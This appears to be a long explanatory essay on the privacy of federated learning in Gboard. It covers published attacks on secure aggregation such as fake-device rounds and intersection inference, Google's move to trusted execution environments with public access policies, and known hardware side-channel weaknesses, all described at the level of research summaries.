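Secure aggregation hides each update within a round, but the group changes from round to round. If the values of users A and B sum to 12, those of B and C to 16, and those of A and C to 14, the server can solve for all three. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, used this idea for membership inference. The server in their attack follows the protocol and needs only a list of who took part in each round.

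Real updates change between rounds, so the equations never fit exactly, and solving them for every parameter multiplies the errors. Kerkouche and colleagues instead reduced each update to a single score for how strongly it suggests that a chosen record was in the training data. The score is a weighted sum of the update's entries, so the score of the aggregate equals the sum of the participants' scores. The server can compute that sum from the aggregate and then work out which participants probably hold the record.

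They tested the attack on small images with 50 participants, ten per round. Five participants held the chosen image. The attack's F1 score, which combines the share of accusations that were right with the share of holders it found, peaked at 0.79 in one test and 0.86 in another. Accusing all 50 participants would score 0.18. The attack became less accurate with more participants or more images per participant.

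These results matter for a few dozen hospitals training a model together, but they do not apply to Gboard. The method needs at least as many rounds as participants, and in practice about twice as many, but Gboard's models train for a few thousand rounds on populations of roughly one to seventeen million phones.

### Surrounding one phone with fake ones

A malicious server can defeat secure aggregation much more directly. Boenisch and colleagues describe a server that admits one real phone to a round and fills the rest with sybil devices, which are fake participants it controls. The fakes all send zeros. In the earlier example, if B and C hold zero, the sum is 5, which is A's value. The cryptography works as designed, but it can't hide the user's value when no other real user contributes to the sum.

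Distributed differential privacy fails along with secure aggregation, because the fake phones add no noise and the real phone adds only its own small share. The server can also send a manipulated model that separates the user's records. This often makes the same record appear in many places in the update, so the server can average the noisy copies to get a clearer one.

In a test with 50 participants holding 20 images each, Boenisch and colleagues could separate out 87% of the target's images according to their table, or 95% according to their text, when all the other participants were fake. The share fell to 40% with ten real participants in the round and to zero with forty. A modest number of honest participants therefore helps a great deal, but the server controls whether a round includes any.

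Their main demonstrations used a noise multiplier of 0.1 shared among 100 phones, so each phone's noise was only about 1% of the clipping limit. If 6,500 phones shared Gboard's central multiplier of 7, each would add almost nine times as much. The recovered images would be worse, but that much noise would still fall far short of local differential privacy.

The server can also try this without fake devices. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese showed in 2021 that it can send different models to different phones, chosen so that every phone except the target's returns an update of zero. Boenisch and colleagues point out that distributed noise still helps, since the other phones are real and each adds its share of the noise. Kerkouche and colleagues consider such active attacks less likely than passive ones, because participants could detect them or use cryptographic checks to prevent them. But Boenisch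 and colleagues assume the server attacks in only a handful of rounds, which would make it harder to catch.

Suliman and Leith make a related objection to the key exchange. A phone must be able to check that the public keys it receives belong to other real phones, and Google runs the system that verifies this. Suliman and Leith conclude that secure aggregation offers no security benefit when one company runs both that system and the server. This goes too far, because the protocol does protect against an insider who can read the server's data but cannot change its code. The objection does hold against the company itself. Hartmann and Kairouz concede that a fully malicious server might get around their guarantee by manipulating the key exchange or by adding enough fake devices. Three months later, Zhang and colleagues nevertheless described distributed noise as a layer of protection "even against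 a malicious server". That is true only of the small share of the noise that the user's own phone adds.

### One Google study, used by both sides

Both sides cite an experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who tested whether the Spanish keyboard model would memorize rare phrases. They added 189 synthetic devices to live Gboard training, carrying 27 phrases of five random words each, such as "extranjera conciertos mercadeo cucharadas segundos". Each phrase was on 1, 4 or 16 devices, and each device held 1, 14 or 200 copies of its phrase.

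After 2,000 rounds, the team gave the model the first two words of each phrase and checked whether the full phrase was among its five most likely completions. The team recovered seven of the 27. Six of those were on sixteen devices with at least 14 copies each, and the seventh was on four devices. The model reproduced none of the nine phrases that were on a single device, even when that device held nothing else. The synthetic devices took part 10 to 100 times as often as real phones, which made memorization more likely. This is good evidence that the finished model keeps one person's phrases private, although the team ran the three-week experiment only once.

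Boenisch and colleagues cite the study as proof that Google can put fake devices into its production system and have them train alongside real users. They also say it demonstrates the server's power to choose who takes part in a round, but it does not. The fake devices joined often because they were always available and ignored the scheduling that spaces out real phones. Each round had 20,000 participants, so all 189 fake devices together would have made up less than 1% of one, and isolating a single user would have taken 19,999.

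The company that runs the server could still create fake participants or lower the minimum size of a round. Gboard checks that participating devices are genuine, but Google also runs that check, so it keeps out fakes created by others but not by Google itself. Daly and colleagues accept that a malicious provider could use fake participants to extract one person's information. They write that a scalable and robust defense, particularly for secure aggregation built on this kind of cryptography, "remains an open problem".

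## Whether users can check what the server does

Secure aggregation and central differential privacy protect users only if the server runs the code that Google describes, and for years nobody outside the company could check whether it did. In *Re-evaluating the Privacy Benefit of Federated Learning* (2023), Suliman, Leith and Halimi compared federated learning under those conditions with a method in which a company collects everyone's raw data, keeps it only in memory, trains a model on it and deletes it immediately. Users would have to trust that company to behave honestly, just as they already have to trust the server in federated learning. The two methods therefore appear "from a privacy point of view, identical".

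Suliman and colleagues list five things that users of federated learning have to trust:

- The server follows the protocol.
- Nobody has designed the model to make users' data easy to reconstruct.
- The system that vouches for the phones' public keys is honest, although the server's operator usually runs it.
- The server puts enough real people in each round and adds no fake devices.
- The software does not let anyone identify users or get around aggregation.

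They tested the second point on simulated phones that trained a model with Gboard's design. The output biases, which reveal typed words in a single update, also revealed them in a sum. Adding more phones to the sum made the attack less effective only when the model had no output biases. Secure aggregation still hides who typed the recovered words, since they could have come from anyone in the group. But whether the server could read the words depended on the inclusion of output biases, a small design choice that users never see.

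The comparison with central training is convincing if the company intends to cheat. It is less convincing if the threat is an insider who can only read the server's memory, since secure aggregation would show that person a sum instead of raw messages. Suliman and colleagues accept that a reputable, well-supervised company may deserve some trust, and they call full protection against an actively malicious service "probably a hopeless endeavour". They still wanted federated learning to require much less trust than it did.

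### What Gboard sent to Google

Suliman and colleagues also intercepted the traffic between Google and a Pixel 4a phone running Gboard with default settings. When the phone checked in for federated learning, it sent data meant to prove that it was a genuine device, including randomly generated folder names that could serve as a fingerprint. Separate telemetry messages recorded the phone's training activity alongside its Android ID, so Google could tell which phones had taken part. The telemetry did not contain what the owner typed. Knowing who took part does not weaken the limit on what the finished model reveals, but it does make it easier to attach a name to an update if somebody reads one.

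The other two findings concern what the server could make a phone do. Before a training round, the server can send a phone a small program that tests whether it qualifies. The phone runs the program on local data and returns the answer without aggregation, so a malicious server could use these programs to extract information. A Google configuration service also decides which group of phones trains each model together. Its requests carry device and account identifiers, so it could place a chosen person in a chosen group. Suliman and colleagues showed that these mechanisms exist but did not show that Google has misused them.

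Zhang and colleagues wrote in their June 2023 white paper that the token proving a phone is genuine contains no device identifiers, and that Google's service neither stores nor analyzes it. They said the service discards the token and connection details, including the phone's IP address, before aggregation, and that its operators keep telemetry logs, but "without persistent device identifiers". They added that each new use of federated learning in Gboard goes through a privacy review, and that code review enforces minimum group sizes.

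The statement about telemetry is hard to reconcile with the Android ID that Suliman and colleagues saw, unless the two concern different logs or Google removes the identifier on arrival. Outsiders could not settle this, because they could intercept what a phone sends but could not see what Google keeps. They also could not confirm that the server discarded IP addresses, enforced minimum group sizes or added the promised noise. The team later acknowledged in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) that phone owners could inspect the software on the device "with substantial effort" but had no way to verify what ran on the server.

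### How confidential federated computations work

The team's answer relies on trusted execution environments (TEEs). A TEE is a hardware-isolated area designed to hide its data from the machine's operator, and it can prove which code it runs. The proof, called remote attestation, starts with a fingerprint of the software, a short value that changes if anyone alters the software. The processor signs the fingerprint with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. Anyone can compile the published source code and check that it produces the same fingerprint.

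Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, use TEEs to let a phone decide in advance what a server may do with its data:

1. Google publishes an access policy. It names the programs that may process the data, the privacy settings they must use and how many times they may use it.
2. A program called the ledger starts in a TEE and creates a pair of keys. Phones encrypt data with the public key. The private key, which decrypts it, stays inside the TEE.
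3. A phone downloads the public key, the policy and the ledger's attestation. It checks that genuine hardware signed the attestation and that a public log lists both the policy and the ledger's code.
4. The phone encrypts its data, binds it to the policy and uploads it.
5. A processing program in another TEE requests access. The ledger checks the program's attestation against the policy, unlocks the data only if they match, and records the use.
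6. The program combines data from many phones, adds the noise that differential privacy requires, and releases the result. Any intermediate results that leave the TEE stay encrypted.

Without the limit on the number of uses, an operator could repeat a noisy calculation many times and average out the noise. The operator can't get around the limit by restarting the ledger to erase its records, because restarting also destroys the keys.

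Eichner and colleagues added the public log in a March 2025 revision. Until then, an auditor could see only the policies that reached phones the auditor had instrumented. An independent nonprofit runs the log, called Rekor, and anyone can detect an attempt to remove or change an entry. Outsiders can therefore find every policy that a phone might accept, even if they don't own a participating phone.

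Users must still take some things on trust even if the hardware works perfectly. Most phones cannot attest to the code of their own apps, so users rely on Google's software on the phone to carry out the checks in step 3. Google publishes that code, but confirming that a particular phone runs it is harder. The ledger also lacks a trustworthy clock, so an operator could give it the wrong time and keep encrypted data usable past its deletion date. Publishing code also protects users only if someone competent reads it. Phones could require an independent auditor's signature before uploading, but Google's production system did not use this safeguard at the time of the 2025 revision.

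### Why fake devices should not help

Unlike secure aggregation, Eichner and colleagues' design protects a user's data even if the other participants are fake. The program in the TEE limits each person's contribution and adds enough noise to hide any one contribution. If phone A holds 5 and every fake phone sends zero, the operator sees 5 plus the full amount of noise, not just phone A's small share of it. Before uploading, the phone can check that the approved program adds the full noise.

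This works only if every number that leaves the TEE carries such protection. In *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) show how a harmless-looking setting could expose someone. Their system can automatically choose how many categories each person may contribute to, based on the 83rd percentile of the number of categories per upload. Suppose Alice's data belongs either to "normal" alone or to both "normal" and "embarrassing". An attacker mixes her upload with 82 fake ones that have one category and 17 that have two. The 83rd smallest of the 100 counts is then 1 if Alice has one category and 2 if she has both, so the setting reveals whether her data belongs to "embarrassing". Cheu and colleagues therefore compute the percentile with differential privacy too.

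### A definition that lets data leave the phone

The 2019 survey that Kairouz and McMahan edited defined federated learning as a method in which raw data is "stored locally and not exchanged or transferred". In 2024 Daly and colleagues proposed a definition without that condition. Under their definition, a complete system should give devices full control over their data, which programs may use it, and how those programs anonymize the results. Encrypted data may leave the phone as long as those controls go with it.

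The new definition no longer includes the claim that made federated learning famous, that training data stays on the phone, or what Boenisch and colleagues call confidentiality. But it comes closer to what those critics wanted from confidentiality, since they objected that the company could read what the phone sent.

The new design also resembles the central training that Suliman and colleagues described, but Google has replaced the company's promise about how it will handle the data with evidence that outsiders can inspect. The critics' version is better in one respect, because their hypothetical company deletes the data immediately, whereas Google stores encrypted uploads until it has enough to begin.

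### What runs this way in production

By late 2026 Google was using TEEs both to analyze data and to train models.

| Use | Status | What phones upload, encrypted | Privacy guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words in Gboard | Deployed by March 2025 | Typed words missing from the phone's dictionary | ε = ln 3, about 1.1, per device per week |
| Topics in Recorder | Deployed by October 2025 | Transcripts from users who opted in | ε = 1 |
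| SafetyCore | Planned use announced May 2026 | Data on how well its safety tools work | No value announced |
| Gboard model training | In production by September 2026 | Raw training data | ρ = 0.215 for one English model |

The first deployment finds words that many people type but that are missing from Gboard's vocabulary. Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025), in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, report that it found 3,600 such words in Indonesian in two days. The previous method, which used local differential privacy, took weeks and often failed in languages with few users. Its ε was 10 per device per day against a server that looked at individual uploads. Leaving δ aside, one device's data can make a result at most three times as likely under the new guarantee, compared with about 22,000 times under the old one. The old guarantee was very weak but required no trust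 in the server's hardware, whereas the new one holds against Google only while the TEE remains secure.

Google's Recorder app records and transcribes speech on Pixel phones. A language model, Gemma 3 4B, sorts the transcripts into topics inside a TEE, and the system releases only noisy counts. Google can change the model's instructions without changing the policy, because the limit on one upload's influence applies whatever the instructions are. Lagzdin and Ramage describe the guarantee of ε = 1 as covering a whole user. Cheu and colleagues explain that the system counts each upload separately, so the guarantee covers a whole user only if the analysts schedule uploads so that each person contributes once. In June 2026, Tandon reported in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* that the system could handle roughly 100,000 inputs in one batch.

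The biggest change is in model training. In the new Gboard system, phones upload encrypted training data once instead of computing updates, and a group of TEEs does all the training. The access policy contains the training program itself, which can include a limit on the privacy loss. If the program crashes, it can resume only from a point after its last published result, because publishing the same round twice with fresh noise would reveal more than the guarantee allows.

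Having all the data available before training starts also improves the privacy guarantee. The old system had to use whichever phones were available. When Daly and colleagues trained a Japanese model that way, 8.5 million phones contributed over 38 days. The new system gathered 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. For an English model, it could use each phone's data at most three times in 5,000 rounds, down from eight. The old system would have needed almost twice as much noise for the same guarantee.

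Daly and colleagues then tested an English model trained in TEEs against the one Gboard was using, with 3.5 million devices in each group. The new model matched the old one on typing speed and on how often people changed Gboard's suggestions. Its ρ was 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the old model, and training took three weeks instead of two months. Google's 2023 model for US English had already reached a similar ρ of 0.25, so the important change is that outsiders can check the new guarantee.

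Daly and colleagues call the system "productionized" but do not report how many of Gboard's models have moved to it. The largest model they have trained this way has 10 million parameters.

For models trained in TEEs, the main danger is that the TEE fails to keep the raw data secret, which could let an attacker get the text itself without reconstructing it. Gradient inversion on a single phone's update is less of a concern because the phone does not send one.

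### Attacks on the hardware

Eichner and colleagues excluded physical attacks, side channels and flaws in the processor from the threats their first system was meant to stop. A side channel is indirect evidence of what a program is doing, such as how long it runs or which parts of memory it uses. An operator who cannot read a TEE's memory can still observe these patterns, which could reveal a decryption key or the random noise added to the result. Anyone who knows the noise can subtract it.

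These exclusions matter more because users most want protection from Google, which writes the software, runs the service and can run it in its own data centers, where it would have physical access to the machines. Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that the system is "not fully robust to a malicious data center operator" if such vulnerabilities exist.

In October 2025 university researchers published TEE.fail, a physical attack on the memory of current Intel and AMD servers that can expose secrets inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and undermine attestation. If an attacker can forge an attestation, a phone may encrypt its data for a program that is not running in a TEE. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for measuring side-channel leaks in TEEs and reports previously unnoticed leaks in privacy applications. One of these applications finds items that many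 people share, as Gboard does when it searches for new words. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to Intel's TDX, one of the two TEE technologies that Google's system uses.

Google researchers Albert Cheu and Adrià Gascón, who helped design confidential federated computations, co-wrote both papers documenting the side-channel weakness. Tandon's slides add the note "With known attacks on current hardware" to the claim that TEEs keep data confidential.

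TEEs still make misuse harder. Previously, an operator willing to break the rules could read updates by changing the server's code. Now the operator must also either attack the hardware successfully or publish a policy that permits the misuse, which auditors can see. This is a real improvement against a careless company or a few rogue employees, but much weaker protection against a determined company with its own hardware experts. An attack through a side channel would leave no trace in the public log. The design also assumes that the chip's manufacturer does not cooperate with Google.

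### Adding secure aggregation inside the TEE

In May 2026 Google announced a design that does not rely on the hardware alone. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a new form of secure aggregation that runs inside a TEE. Each phone sends its data in a single message, whereas earlier versions required phones to stay online for several exchanges with the server and one another.

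Each phone encrypts its value so that adding the encrypted messages also adds the values and the keys inside them. The server can therefore compute an encrypted total without decrypting anyone's contribution. Small committees of phones hold pieces of information that together decrypt the total, which already has noise added. No individual value appears unencrypted in the server's memory, even inside the TEE, so an attacker who defeats the hardware must still break the encryption to read one. Attestation lets outsiders check that the server runs the published protocol.

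Google plans to use this design for SafetyCore, an Android service that supports features such as warnings about unwanted content. Engineers want to know how often its detectors are right without seeing the content that triggered them.

Users would still have to trust the software on their phones and the people who review the published code. They would also need enough of the phones on the committees to follow the protocol. If Google could fill a committee with fake devices and also defeat the TEE, both layers would probably fail.

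The design also works only for calculations the server can perform as sums, although Gascón and Raykova hope to extend it. Recorder's language model has to process a transcript to find its topic, and Gboard's new training system has to process what people typed. Both decrypt individual data inside the TEE, so the secrecy of the most revealing uploads still depends on the hardware.
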